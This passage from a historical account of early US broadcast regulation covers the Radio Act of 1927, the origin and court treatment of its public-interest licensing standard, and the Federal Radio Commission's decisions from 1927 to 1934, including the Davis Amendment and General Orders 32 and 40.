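Moss and Fein agree with Hazlett that Congress knew about property rights and deliberately rejected them, but they think he is wrong about why. In the debates they found a persistent fear that a few companies would control what the public heard, and members who shared it saw danger in a right that owners could buy and sell. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, somebody could start another, but that nobody could do the same if it bought the powerful radio stations, because the number of stations was limited.

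The department treated a license as belonging to the equipment, so anyone who bought a station normally got the license with it. When Davis testified, Senator James Couzens of Michigan asked what would stop one company from buying all of Chicago's stations. Davis replied that there was no absolute right of transfer and no sign yet of a monopoly. Couzens did not object to owners selling their equipment, but he did not want them to charge extra for the government's permission.

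Moss and Fein point out that the ban on foreign control of stations counts against the bargain Hazlett describes, because it reduced the number of people to whom an established broadcaster could sell. The speeches about monopoly are weaker evidence, because a legislator who wanted influence over broadcasters would also have given them, and Moss and Fein concede that some of the talk may have been cover. They also acknowledge that Congress never fully explained why antitrust law would not be enough. A limit on how many stations one company could own might have met Johnson's objection without any official judging a station's service. Still, concern about monopoly predated the Oak Leaves ruling. Hoover had told Congress in 1924 that the public should keep possession of the ether and that stations should have only temporary permits.

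### Lawsuits across state lines

Apart from any fear of monopoly, Congress had practical reasons to doubt that courts alone could control interference. Eight stations sharing a channel form 28 pairs that might interfere with each other, or about 2,500 pairs across 89 channels, not counting those on adjacent frequencies. Most of these disputes would never have gone to court, because owners would have settled once a few cases had made the rule clear, as neighbors usually do over land. But the rule might have varied from state to state, with one judge requiring 50 kHz of separation and another 10.

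At night the interfering station was often in another state. An Illinois judge could protect WGN's listeners from a Chicago rival much more easily than from a station in Ohio, over which he might have no jurisdiction. Federal courts could hear disputes between citizens of different states, but suing there was slow and made fault no easier to prove.

No American station had a prior claim to the Canadian channels, so there was no obvious plaintiff when 41 stations occupied or overlapped them. The commission removed the stations from those channels.

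### City ordinances

Cities had also been trying to regulate radio, though Kirkpatrick (2011) argues in *Regulation before Regulation* that most accounts leave this out. In 1923 Atchison, Kansas, made it illegal to cause unnecessary electrical disturbances in the atmosphere. Chicago's mayor appointed a radio commission in 1924. Hundreds of places passed rules against interference, but most targeted badly shielded appliances and other electrical equipment, which broadcast licensing would not have covered.

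Minneapolis went much further early in 1927, just before the Radio Act passed. Its ordinance required transmitters to be outside the city limits, with more powerful stations farther out. It also barred local stations from broadcasting at the same time. The city could revoke a violator's license or cut off its electricity. At about the same time, Milwaukee's council tried to impose a weekly "silent night", when local stations would stay off the air so that listeners could hear distant ones.

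Some federal officials were open to local control. In 1925 Davis wrote to an engineer at the Radio Corporation of America that it hardly mattered to New York or Washington "whether one or a dozen stations operate in Minneapolis". He wanted the federal government to keep ultimate authority, but doubted that Washington could limit the number of stations efficiently. Later that year Hoover suggested that regional boards choose the licensees within a national plan of frequencies. Broadcasters objected, and the chairman of General Electric told Hoover, "There is no such thing as a region in broadcasting".

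Kirkpatrick sees the 1927 Act partly as an effort to contain these local schemes. The Minneapolis ordinance came too late to have shaped it much, and he does not claim that Congress was responding directly to the cities. But his examples show that people at the time could imagine dividing the work of regulation. In 1927, however, the court in *Whitehurst v. Grimes* struck down a local tax on broadcasters because all radio communication was, it held, interstate. This left cities little room to license stations.

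### Whether licensing was the only remedy

The Supreme Court later wrote, in a passage Hazlett quotes, that only the government could bring order to broadcast frequencies. The events of 1926 partly support this, since a national body was needed to fix the spacing of channels, keep American stations off Canada's frequencies and deal with interference that crossed several states at night. But that body did not have to compare the merits of applicants. It could have recorded who was using each frequency, where and at what power, and left owners to sue intruders or sell to newcomers. Stations were already changing hands with the department's approval, and Wilson had supplied a rule for deciding between two stations.

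Such a registry would have favored the earliest stations, including those that owed their frequencies to Hoover, and it would have let buyers accumulate stations, as Couzens feared. These objections are serious, but they concern who should control broadcasting. A registry might have dealt with interference about as well as a licensing commission could. No one had time to find out, because the Oak Leaves ruling was only about three months old when the Radio Act became law.

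## The Radio Act of 1927 and its public-interest standard

Both houses of Congress had already passed radio bills when Donovan's opinion of July 8, 1926 left the Department of Commerce without control over frequencies. On March 15 the House passed a bill by Wallace White, a Maine Republican who had sat in Hoover's first conference. It gave the licensing power to the Secretary of Commerce and a secondary role to a commission. On July 2 the Senate passed a substitute by Clarence Dill, a Democrat from Washington State, that gave the power to an independent commission. Many senators did not want a single official to decide who could broadcast and were especially wary of Hoover, who seemed likely to run for president. President Coolidge disliked new independent agencies and wanted radio to stay with the department.

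Negotiators from the two houses worked out a compromise that winter. The House accepted it on January 29, 1927, and the Senate on February 18, and Coolidge signed it on February 23.

### One year of commission rule

The compromise gave each side its preferred licensing body in turn. Under the *United States Radio Act of 1927* (1927), the new Federal Radio Commission would hold the licensing powers for one year from its first meeting, after which most of them would pass to the Secretary. The commission would still revoke licenses, hear appeals from the Secretary's decisions and rule on disputed applications. Because the licensing body would change, much of the Act refers only to "the licensing authority".

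The Secretary's share would probably have been smaller than it looked, because any interested party could send an application to the commission by filing a protest within ten days. With so few good channels, someone would usually have had a reason to protest. Congress seems to have expected the commission to become a part-time body after its first year, since members' pay was to change from $10,000 a year to $30 a day. At that rate, a commissioner would have had to work about 333 days a year to earn the same amount.

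Congress divided the country into five zones and allowed no more than one commissioner from each. No more than three commissioners could belong to the same party, and none could have a financial interest in making radio equipment or running stations. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent. Their first terms ranged from two to six years so that one seat would open each year.

### The new powers

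The Act fixed the defects that the Intercity and Zenith cases had exposed in the 1912 law. The commission could refuse a license unless it found that the station would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", though it had to offer the applicant a hearing first. It could also set each station's frequency, power, hours and location. Breaking any condition of a license was a crime, with a fine of up to $500 for each offense. Violating the Act itself could bring a fine of $5,000, five years in prison, or both.

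The commission could also decide what kind of service each class of station should provide, and make special rules for chain broadcasting, in which several stations carried the same program. Anyone who wanted to build a new station first needed a construction permit. This spared the commission from refusing a license to an owner who had already paid for a transmitter.

A broadcasting license could last no more than three years. It let the holder use a channel but not own it, and gave no right to continue once the term ended. Congress kept a narrower form of the December 1926 waiver, under which every applicant had to give up any claim to a frequency, based on previous use, "as against the regulatory powers of the United States". The commission could change a station's frequency or hours without the owner's consent if it judged this would serve the public. In an emergency the President could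 close stations or take them over, in return for compensation.

The commission also had to distribute licenses, frequencies, hours and power so as to give "fair, efficient, and equitable radio service" to the different states and communities. This requirement was narrower than the general public-interest test, but Congress did not explain how to measure equity. A state could have claimed its share by population, area or the number of people who wanted to run stations.

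### Monopoly and speech

The fear of monopoly that Moss and Fein found in the debates produced several provisions. One required the commission to refuse a license to any company that a federal court had found guilty, in a final judgment, of monopolizing radio communication, including through control of the manufacture or sale of equipment. The Federal Trade Commission had accused the Radio Corporation of America and its partners of this kind of conduct in 1924. But the provision covered only monopolizing after the Act became law, and an accusation alone did not trigger it.

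A court that convicted a station owner under the antitrust laws could revoke the owner's license as an extra penalty. The Act also restricted mergers between radio companies and telegraph or telephone companies that might substantially reduce competition. Neither provision limited how many stations one company could own. The main safeguard against the buying-up of stations, which Senator Couzens feared, was that the licensing authority had to consent in writing to any transfer.

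A station that gave airtime to one candidate for public office had to give the candidate's rivals equal opportunities, and it could not censor what any of them said. An owner could legally avoid this obligation by refusing all candidates. Stations also had to name the sponsor of any program they were paid to broadcast.

Section 29 denied the licensing authority any "power of censorship" and forbade regulations that would interfere with free speech on the radio. It also banned obscene, indecent or profane language. The ban on censorship was hard to reconcile with the licensing test, because a commission comparing the service of two stations would naturally look at their programs. Congress did not explain how the commission could judge programs without censoring them, and the problem reached the courts when the commission refused licenses in the early 1930s.

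An applicant whom the commission refused could appeal to the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia. If the commission revoked a station's license, the station could appeal either to that court or to the federal district court for the area where its transmitter stood. The D.C. judges could take new evidence, change the commission's decision and enter whatever judgment seemed just to them, so in effect they could choose the licensee themselves.

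### Words from railroad law

The phrase "convenience and necessity" came from the regulation of railroads and utilities. In 1892 New York began to require a certificate of public convenience and necessity before a company could build a new railroad, and other states extended the idea to streetcars, gas, electricity and telephones. Lawmakers wanted to prevent a second company from laying tracks or pipes beside the first when there was not enough business for both. In 1920 Congress adopted the test for interstate railroads, which then needed approval from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to build or abandon a line. The same law used "public interest" as the test for letting one railroad take control of another.

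Both ideas came up at the radio conference of November 1925. Hoover told the delegates that the ether was a public medium and that only a benefit to the public could justify using it. The National Association of Broadcasters asked for a licensing test of "convenience and necessity". In March 1926 White told the House that the conference had wanted licenses to go only to stations that would benefit the public, were necessary in the public interest or would help develop the art of radio. He said his committee had written this principle into its bill.

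Dill later gave a different account. According to Newton Minow, who chaired the FCC in the early 1960s, Dill said that the drafters could not agree on a standard until a young lawyer on loan from the ICC suggested words that other federal laws already used. Dill was there, and the wording does resemble the railroad statutes, but he was recalling the conversation more than thirty years later. The broadcasters had also asked for most of the phrase before either house passed its bill, so the lawyer may have supplied the final wording but is very unlikely to have introduced the idea.

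The drafters do not seem to have chosen each word with care. The Act uses "public convenience, interest, or necessity" in some sections and "public interest, convenience, or necessity" in another. The railroad test required both convenience and necessity, but the radio law joined its terms with "or", so on a literal reading any one of them was enough. Congress did not define any of the terms.

### Why the words did not fit broadcasting

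When a company applied to build a second railroad between two towns, the regulator had a fairly definite question to answer. It could estimate the traffic, see whether the existing line could carry it and work out whether both lines could cover their costs. If the regulator refused the application, the existing railroad kept its monopoly, but the regulator also controlled its rates and could make it serve all customers, so the public got some protection against high prices and poor service in return for giving up competition.

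Little of this applied to a broadcasting station. Listeners paid nothing, so there was no rate for a commission to hold down. The station could set its own advertising prices and had no duty to put anyone on the air. The Act did allow the commission to revoke a license after the ICC or another federal body certified that the holder had charged unreasonable rates or failed to provide reasonable facilities, but that applied to companies that already had such duties, such as those sending radiotelegrams for hire.

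The commission also had more applicants to consider than railroad regulators, who usually had one proposal before them and asked whether the public needed it. In 1927 far more people wanted to broadcast than the band could hold at acceptable quality, so the commission mainly had to choose among them. Evidence that a city needed another station did not help the commission choose among a church, a department store and a newspaper that all wanted to run one.

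Harm to an existing company was central to the railroad test, because the loss of traffic might leave both lines unable to cover their costs. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question differently for broadcasting in 1940, thirteen years after the public-interest standard became federal broadcasting law. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers*, it held that the FCC did not have to weigh economic injury to a rival station for its own sake when it considered an application.

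### The commission's own definition

In 1928 the commission held hearings for stations whose service it had challenged, and the stations' lawyers complained that it had never defined the standard. It answered on August 23 with a statement that appears in the Federal Radio Commission's *Second Annual Report* (1928). It argued that a precise definition covering every future case was "manifestly impossible" and that the courts would have to supply the meaning gradually. It noted that the same words also governed amateurs, ships and aircraft, but it was willing to state some general principles for broadcasting.

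Several of them concerned reception. The commission would rather have fewer stations than have listeners suffer interference. It wanted some channels for powerful stations that could reach distant farms, some for regional stations and some for small local ones. Transmitters of 500 watts or more generally did not belong in crowded neighborhoods, where they would drown out other stations on nearby receivers. An owner who did not bother to control his frequency was not entitled to a license.

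The commission allowed stations a frequency error of up to 500 cycles and called this very lenient. Two stations assigned to the same channel could both comply and still be 1,000 cycles apart if they erred in opposite directions, so listeners would still hear the whistle. But a station owner could at least use an instrument to check whether he was following the rule.

The principles about programs were much less definite. The commission wanted to avoid too much duplication and would favor a station that offered something others in its region did not. It disapproved of big-city stations that mostly played phonograph records, because people there could buy the records themselves. Advertising had to be incidental to a real service. The commission said listeners generally disliked hearing merchandise prices read out, but it conceded that in some places, particularly Iowa, these announcements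 might serve as a sort of local market. It warned broadcasters against using their time for private quarrels. It would also consider an applicant's character, finances and past record.

The statement ended by making the test comparative. Perhaps every station gave some service, the commission wrote, but those that gave the least "must be sacrificed for those who give the most". A station that had done nothing wrong could therefore lose its license if a better applicant wanted its channel. Earlier licenses counted for little, since the commission said it had renewed every station at first only to find out which served the public best. A station seeking renewal also bore the burden of proving that renewal would serve the public.

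Louis Caldwell, the commission's new general counsel, issued the statement, which Radio Broadcast described as "virtually the Commission's plan of defense" for the lawsuits it expected. The prospect of lawsuits probably explains why so much of the statement concerns engineering, where the commission's position was strongest. The statement gives no method for weighing one principle against another, so a station with good reception and dull programs might rank above or below one with the opposite qualities. The commission expanded on the part about programs in its Great Lakes decision of 1929.

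### The intelligible principle

Some of the stations also argued that the standard was so vague as to make the Act unconstitutional. Judge Wilkerson had objected to Hoover's powers in the Zenith case on the same ground, that Congress may not delegate lawmaking itself.

The Supreme Court stated its modern test for delegations of legislative power in *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States*, in April 1928, fourteen months after the Radio Act became law. Congress had let the President adjust tariffs to offset differences between production costs at home and abroad, and an importer objected. The Court upheld the arrangement because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for the President to follow. The tariff law gave him a cost difference to calculate, even if the costs were hard to determine. The Radio Act contained no comparable formula, so *Hampton* did not settle whether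 the public-interest standard was definite enough.

The Court answered that question in *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Brothers* (1933). WJKS, the only station in Gary, Indiana, had asked for full-time use of 560 kHz. Two Chicago stations, a mortgage company's WIBO and a church's WPCC, shared that frequency. The commission's examiner heard the evidence and recommended refusing the request, but the commission granted it and ended both Chicago licenses.

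The commission's findings, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out, closely followed the principles of 1928. About 800,000 people lived in the industrial region around Gary, and 60 percent of them were foreign-born. WJKS broadcast programs for Hungarian, Polish, Mexican and many other listeners, along with safety talks for steelworkers, but interference came within three miles of its transmitter. WIBO's programs were almost entirely commercial, and many came from a national network that other Chicago stations also carried. WPCC broadcast only its own church's religious material, and another Chicago station gave more time to religion. The commission concluded that listeners would lose no type of program if WIBO and WPCC closed.

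It also relied on the Davis Amendment, a 1928 law that required broadcasting facilities to be divided equally among the five zones and, within each zone, among the states by population. By the commission's count, Indiana had 22 percent less than its share and Illinois 55 percent more.

A divided D.C. court reversed the decision as arbitrary, finding that the Chicago stations served the public at least as well as WJKS. By then, Congress had already reduced that court's power. In 1930 the Supreme Court had refused to review one of the D.C. court's radio decisions because the lower court could rewrite licensing decisions and was therefore acting as an administrative agency. Congress responded by limiting appeals to questions of law and making the commission's findings of fact conclusive if substantial evidence supported them. The change allowed the Supreme Court to review radio cases and stopped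 judges from overturning a decision just because they would have preferred another station.

The Supreme Court restored the commission's decision. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the licensing test was not "so indefinite as to confer an unlimited power", in an opinion printed in NAB Reports, the broadcasters' trade association bulletin. He said the test's meaning came from the rest of the Act, the nature of radio and the "scope, character, and quality of services". When the commission was adjusting shares between states, its meaning also depended on the relative advantages to the public. Hughes compared the test to the public-interest standard for railroad mergers, which the Court had upheld the year before.

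The nature of radio gives the standard some meaning, because it shows why somebody must limit the number of stations and keep them apart. It helps much less in choosing between Polish programs and network comedy, and "quality of services" is nearly as open as "public interest". The Indiana quota made the case easier than it would have been with two stations from the same state. Still, the ruling let the commission take a license from a profitable station without compensating its owner. WIBO had cost about $346,000, but the Court held that people who invest in stations do so subject to Congress's power to regulate them.

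### The standard in current law

When Congress replaced the Radio Act in 1934, it kept the public-interest test for licensing in the new Communications Act. The following year the Supreme Court struck down two laws for delegating too much power to the President, the only statutes it has ever struck down on that ground. One let him ban certain shipments of oil without saying when he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for almost any industry. In 1943 the Court upheld the radio standard against another challenge, in a case about network contracts.

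The latest major ruling is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), in which the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the charges that telephone companies pay to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion kept the intelligible-principle test, which requires Congress to make clear the general policy an agency must follow and the boundaries of its power. Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decision will affect the whole national economy than when it concerns a narrow technical matter.

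Kagan listed "public interest" among the standards the Court has approved, along with "just and reasonable" rates and air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health". But she added that the Court had read each phrase together with the rest of its statute, which supplied the content that the words lacked. The subsidy law itself let the FCC adopt further principles for the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Kagan saw no danger in this, because any new principle had to be consistent with the law's detailed limits. An agency whose statute contained the old radio phrase and little else would therefore have a weaker defense than the FCC did.

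Justice Neil Gorsuch and two colleagues dissented, so a stricter rule has some support on the Court. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), nevertheless calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". The *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog suggests that the majority has lost interest in tightening it because other changes have addressed the same concern. Courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, and they now expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. An open-ended licensing standard would probably survive a constitutional challenge today, but the agency would have more trouble using it to claim powers Congress had not clearly mentioned.

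### Whether Congress should have been more specific

The best argument for an open standard in 1927 was the failure of the 1912 Act, which set detailed wavelength rules for ships. The new Act covered sending "pictures" and even power by radio, while television was still experimental. A legislature could not have kept up with such changes by amending a table of frequencies.

Congress also could not have assigned the frequencies itself. Moving one station changed the interference for several others, on its new channel and on adjacent channels. Somebody had to keep adjusting the assignments as equipment improved and complaints came in.

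These are strong reasons to let an agency make engineering decisions, but much weaker reasons to give it an open-ended test for choosing who gets a license. Congress could have held a lottery, sold the licenses, favored whoever came first, or ranked the applicants by type, as Hoover's first conference had recommended. Any of these rules would have worked just as well after a change in technology. But each would have produced obvious losers. Members who feared monopoly, members who wanted better reception for farmers and members friendly to the existing stations could all vote for the public interest, which may have been a large part of the phrase's appeal.

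Because the standard was so open, applicants could not tell in advance what would satisfy the commission. An owner might have built his station reasonably believing that playing records was a service, and learned otherwise only from the statement of August 1928. Licenses were limited to three years, and in the early years they were much shorter in practice, so he had to worry about the commission's preferences almost constantly.

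A vague test also rewards people who are good at persuading the officials who apply it. Listeners and prominent supporters sent the commission thousands of letters and petitions on behalf of the challenged stations. The commission complained that broadcasters and their spokesmen had been the loudest voices, and that it had not heard enough of "the real voice of the listening public". It noted that Iowa's broadcasters had made an impressive showing whenever price advertising came up, and doubted that it had heard both sides, but it still made an allowance for Iowa.

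It was also hard to tell when the commission had chosen the wrong station. The public could judge a utility regulator partly by the rates people paid, and the radio commission's engineering by whether the interference stopped. But a rejected applicant might have provided a better service than the station that won, and nobody could hear the programs it would have broadcast.

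## The Federal Radio Commission as a temporary agency, 1927 to 1934

The FRC first met on March 15, 1927. Under the Act, it had one year to deal with 732 stations before most of its licensing powers passed to the Secretary of Commerce. Congress had adjourned without funding it, so it worked in rooms that Hoover lent it at the Department of Commerce.

The Senate had confirmed only three of the commission's five members: Admiral William Bullard, Judge Eugene Sykes and Colonel John Dillon. Henry Bellows, who had managed station WCCO in Minneapolis, and Orestes Caldwell, a trade-magazine editor, started work without confirmation or pay. Dillon died on October 8. Bellows resigned on October 31 to run WCCO again, and the magazine Radio Broadcast blamed Congress for his departure. Bullard died on November 24. For the next four months Sykes was the only confirmed member.

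### Money, staff and caseload

In the year ending June 30, 1928, the commission had $102,186, about half of it from the Commerce Department's enforcement budget. It spent $92,545, less than a good station could cost to run for a year, and most of that went to salaries.

The Federal Radio Commission (1928) told Congress that it had no legal division until June 25, 1928, and no engineering division until August 1. Until then it borrowed a lawyer from the Justice Department, officers from the Army and Navy, and the physicist J. H. Dellinger from the Bureau of Standards. Dellinger then became its chief engineer, but he and the general counsel, Louis Caldwell, agreed to stay only for a limited time.

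Funding improved after that. The Federal Radio Commission (1929) reported an appropriation of $355,183 for the following year, of which it spent $275,345. Its staff, including the commissioners, grew from 31 in July 1928 to 90 a year later. In the same twelve months it received 6,927 applications, about 23 per working day. The commissioners reviewed them personally and held 229 hearings, although there were only three commissioners for ten weeks in early 1929.

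### The decision to keep nearly every station

The commission began with four days of public hearings on whether to extend the broadcast band and whether to reduce the spacing between channels from 10 kHz to 7 kHz, which would have produced 136 channels instead of 96. Industry speakers opposed both ideas, and the commission rejected them. There were good engineering reasons for keeping 10 kHz, but *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927*, a study of political pressure on the commission, notes that engineers with corporate ties dominated the testimony. Their employers had little to gain from making room for newcomers.

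The commission then restored the channel plan that had broken down in 1926. It gave a temporary permit to every station that had held a license under the old law and applied in time, and it moved stations that were broadcasting between channels or on Canada's channels. On June 15, 1927, it put a wider reallocation into effect, with 50 kHz between stations in the same city, a figure the judge in the Oak Leaves case had also mentioned. The reallocation required many stations to share time.

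Interference from too many stations remained the main problem. The Federal Radio Commission (1927) admitted that no plan could end interference without eliminating at least 400 stations, but it eliminated hardly any. Sykes later told a House committee that if the commission had refused 150 or 200 licenses, the resulting lawsuits and injunctions would have "tied up" almost the whole band. This fear was reasonable, since the commission had no lawyers of its own and no court had yet tested the Act. The Act also gave the commission no way to buy stations out.

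The reallocation reduced interference within large cities, but stations sharing a channel still produced whistles that ruined reception in the countryside. In November the commission designated the channels from 600 to 1,000 kHz for clearing. It first asked the stations there to agree among themselves on hours and power, and threatened to hold hearings if they did not. This resembled the arrangement on 360 meters in 1922, except that the commission could now refuse to renew a license.

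Meanwhile, the commission kept all stations on short licenses. The first ran for 60 days, and the commission renewed or extended them a dozen times before November 11, 1928, sometimes for only a month. Commissioner Caldwell said that engineering theory could not predict how far each station's signal would carry, so the commission needed to observe a full winter before granting longer terms. Short terms made sense as an experiment, but an owner deciding whether to buy a new transmitter could not count on having a frequency for more than a few weeks.

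### The advantage of established stations

With every channel full, a station that wanted a better frequency had to show which other station should give way. The commission notified the stations that stood to lose, and at least one usually objected. Each side had to present its past record of service and its resources for producing programs. An established station could do this easily, but a newcomer had no record to present.

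The commission had little time or expertise to examine the claims itself. Commissioner Harold Lafount, Dillon's successor, did, however, travel 8,206 miles around the western zone in the winter of 1927–28. He spoke with representatives of 102 of its 122 stations and 96 people who wanted licenses, but only 141 listeners.

Technical rules also favored wealthier owners. The commission urged owners to install modern control equipment to keep their stations within the 500-cycle limit on frequency error. The limit was necessary, but an owner who could not afford the equipment risked his license.

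Critics thought the commission was favoring stations affiliated with the networks, then called chains. The commission denied this, saying that it chose stations for the best positions by their history, popularity, equipment and obedience to the rules, and that many joined a chain only afterwards. It cited WEBC in Superior, Wisconsin. In June 1928 the commission raised the station's evening power from 250 to 1,000 watts for the summer so that President Coolidge would have good reception at his vacation home, and WEBC soon joined a large chain. The denial may well have been true, but a commission that rewarded popularity and good equipment would pick many of the stations that a network also wanted, so it could help the networks without intending to.

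### The Davis Amendment

The commission's one-year authority expired on March 15, 1928, before Congress had renewed it. Senator Dill and Representative White, who had written the Act, complained that the commission had not eliminated enough stations. Ewin Davis, a Tennessee Democrat, said that the commission served the large broadcasters and had neglected its duty to provide fair service to every part of the country.

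The commission had already denied discriminating against the South, saying the region had started with fewer stations and sent in fewer applications. Even if that was true, a policy of keeping existing stations would preserve the imbalance.

Davis attached his amendment to the bill renewing the commission. The amendment entitled the people of all five zones to "equality of radio broadcasting service, both of transmission and of reception". The commission had to give each zone, as nearly as possible, an equal share of licenses, frequencies, hours and power, so far as there were applications. It then had to divide each zone's share among its states by population. If a zone left part of its share unused, the commission could issue temporary licenses for that part in another zone.

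David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America, the National Association of Broadcasters and Commissioner Caldwell all opposed the amendment. Sykes, who came from Mississippi, told Davis that he would welcome clearer instructions. *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927* cites the historian Philip Rosen's suggestion that Congress passed the amendment to appease southern members, who threatened to delay the whole bill. The amendment became law on March 28. Congress extended the commission for only one more year and set every commissioner's term to end on February 23, 1929.

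The commission's figures for mid-1928 show both why the South complained and why the remedy was awkward:

| Zone | Population (millions) | Area (square miles) | Stations | Total power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (Northeast) | 27.4 | 129,110 | 128 | 228,135 |
| Second (Pennsylvania to Michigan and Kentucky) | 28.1 | 247,517 | 112 | 109,990 |
| Third (South) | 28.1 | 761,895 | 116 | 59,535 |
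| Fourth (Midwest) | 26.8 | 658,148 | 206 | 162,805 |
| Fifth (West) | 11.3 | 1,774,437 | 134 | 67,145 |

The South had 23 percent of the population but less than 10 percent of the broadcasting power. Equal shares would have given each zone about 125,500 watts, doubling the South's power and cutting the Northeast's almost in half. Reception would still have been unequal, because the western zone would have had more than twice as much power per person as the northeastern one, spread over nearly fourteen times the area. The commission pointed out that service depended first on distance and area, and found the clause on borrowing facilities almost useless because hardly any region had any to spare.

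The commissioners also disagreed about timing. The majority thought the law required an immediate reallocation of the whole band. Ira Robinson, who had joined the commission in March and become its chairman, thought they should equalize gradually, as applications came in. The majority ordered the reallocation on August 30, in General Order 40, and it took effect in November.

### General Order 32

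On May 25, 1928, eight weeks after Congress renewed its authority, the commission issued General Order 32. The commission told 164 stations that it doubted they deserved new licenses and gave them until July 9 to prove that they served the public interest. Of these stations, 91 were in the Midwestern zone, which had more stations than any other, and none were in the southern zone. The commission considered inspectors' reports on individual stations and the need to thin out overcrowded zones when it chose the 164, so a station's location could count against it.

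About 110 stations appeared at the hearings in Washington, and another 14 sent affidavits. The commission split into two panels on the second day and heard about ten cases a day, finishing in under two weeks. Its general counsel had taken the post only two weeks before the hearings began. He had represented the *Chicago Tribune*, owner of WGN, at the commission's first hearings in 1927.

The commission did not penalize 81 of the stations. It cut the power of 12, put 4 on probation and kept 5 on the air through mergers with other stations. Of the 62 that closed, 26 lost their cases before the commission, 32 defaulted and 4 surrendered their licenses. About four in five stations that contested the order stayed on the air. For many small owners, a trip to Washington may have cost more than the station was worth.

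The order removed about 9 percent of the country's stations, far fewer than the 400 the commission had said needed to be removed. That spring, engineers advising the commission had proposed a plan with room for at most 340 stations, roughly half the existing number.

The commission faced few of the lawsuits that Sykes had feared. By October, only one of the 62 deleted stations had appealed to the D.C. court. Two Chicago stations whose power the commission had cut from 500 watts to 100 had sued in federal court there, claiming that the Radio Act was unconstitutional. Judge Wilkerson, who had acquitted Zenith in 1926, upheld the Act and refused a temporary injunction. He held that building and operating a station under the old law created no property right against federal regulation. The commission could perhaps have been bolder in 1927, but the stations it had now acted against were mostly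 weak, and owners with more money could mount a stronger legal challenge.

### General Electric's appeal

General Electric had operated WGY in Schenectady, New York, since 1922 and had used 790 kHz since 1923. The station's November 1927 license allowed it to broadcast at 50,000 watts at any hour. In the reallocation of November 1928, the commission gave the channel full-time to KGO in Oakland, California, a 10,000-watt station that General Electric also owned. WGY had to stop broadcasting each evening at sunset in Oakland, which averaged 7:56 p.m. Schenectady time in December and 10:32 p.m. in June. General Electric and the State of New York both appealed.

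General Electric argued that the restriction on WGY's hours took its property and did not serve the public. In *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1929), Chief Justice Martin accepted only the second argument. He wrote that Congress could regulate stations and that a reasonable limit on WGY's hours would stand, but he found this one unreasonable. The company had invested a reported $1.5 million in the station and used it to develop important equipment. More than two million people lived within 100 miles of WGY, and many of them depended on it for reliable service.

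The commission replied that WGY's hours were part of a national plan. It had set aside 40 channels for powerful stations, eight in each zone, and letting WGY broadcast full-time would give the Northeast a ninth. Martin was not persuaded that one exception would seriously damage the plan, or that interference with KGO would harm the public as much as silencing WGY. But he admitted that the court had "but little information" about KGO. General Electric, which owned both stations, had no reason to emphasize what Oakland's listeners might lose.

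The D.C. court ordered the commission to restore WGY's full hours. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1930, and Congress then stopped the D.C. court from rewriting licensing decisions. The ruling gave WGY no ownership of its frequency, but the station's investment and long service helped it win, an argument that a newcomer with equally good plans could not have made. The ruling also exposed a weakness in judging a national plan one station at a time, because every powerful station could argue that its own exception would do little damage.

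### Annual renewal and political pressure

The short mandate arguably made the commission more accountable. The South's complaint was real, and the commission had done little about it until renewal approached. The deadline gave southern members of Congress a way to overcome industry opposition. It probably also pushed the commission to use its power to refuse licenses, which it had avoided for a year.

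The pressure came from members of Congress who could threaten to hold up the bill, not from listeners as a whole, and the members used that threat to win regional quotas. Dill and White wanted fewer stations, but the amendment did not limit the total number. The commission had to find a politically acceptable distribution within the same 90 channels, and its list of 164 doubtful stations included none from the South.

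Annual renewal also weakened the safeguards in the original Act. The 1928 law replaced the commissioners' staggered terms with terms that all ended on the same day, less than a year later. By the end of February 1929, Sykes was the only one of the original five commissioners still serving.

Some of the commission's caution came from its lack of engineers and lawyers. Even with a ten-year mandate, it would have been tempted to keep existing stations and accept their evidence. More money in the first year might have done more for its independence than a longer mandate. Still, its short mandate helped Congress extract favors for regions more than it helped Congress get the interference fixed.

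### From the FRC to the FCC

In December 1929 Congress extended the commission's authority indefinitely. Members again served staggered terms, which the Federal Radio Commission (1932) listed as ending in different years from 1933 to 1938. The commission had 124 employees in mid-1932. That July the President transferred the Commerce Department's Radio Division to it, and the *FRC Annual Report Fiscal Year 1933* put the staff at 237.

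The zone quotas remained hard to apply. In June 1930 the commission replaced its first method with a system of units, which gave each station a value based on its type of channel, power, hours and other factors. The units made it easier to compare a full-time station with two that shared a frequency, but they also showed how unequal the zones still were. Congress repealed the Davis Amendment in 1936.

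By then the FRC no longer existed. The *First Annual Report of the Federal Communications Commission* (1936) states that the Communications Act, which created the FCC and gave it authority over interstate and foreign communication by wire and radio, was approved on June 19, 1934. The Act kept the public-interest test for broadcast licenses. Two of the FRC's last commissioners, Sykes and Thad Brown, moved to the FCC.

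## General Order 40 and the loss of educational stations, 1928 to 1934

The Davis Amendment of March 1928 required the FRC to divide broadcasting facilities equally among the five zones. The commission did so through General Order 40, which it issued on August 30, 1928, and put into effect on November 11. The order also limited how many stations could reach large areas at night, and few of those places went to colleges, churches or labor unions.

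### The channel plan

That spring, engineers advising the commission had proposed dividing the 90 American channels into three groups. They wanted 50 for one powerful station each, 36 for regional stations and 4 for small local ones. The trade associations of the broadcasters, dealers and manufacturers asked for as little change as the law allowed. The order that the Federal Radio Commission adopted was a compromise:

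| Use | Channels | Stations at night | Maximum power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 | One in the whole country | 25,000 |
| High-power regional | 4 | Shared by two or more zones | 5,000 |
| Regional | 35 | Usually shared by two or three zones | 1,000 |
| Regional, all zones | 5 | Shared by all five zones | 1,000 |
| Local | 6 | Many in every zone | 100 |
| Canadian | 6 | No American stations | None |

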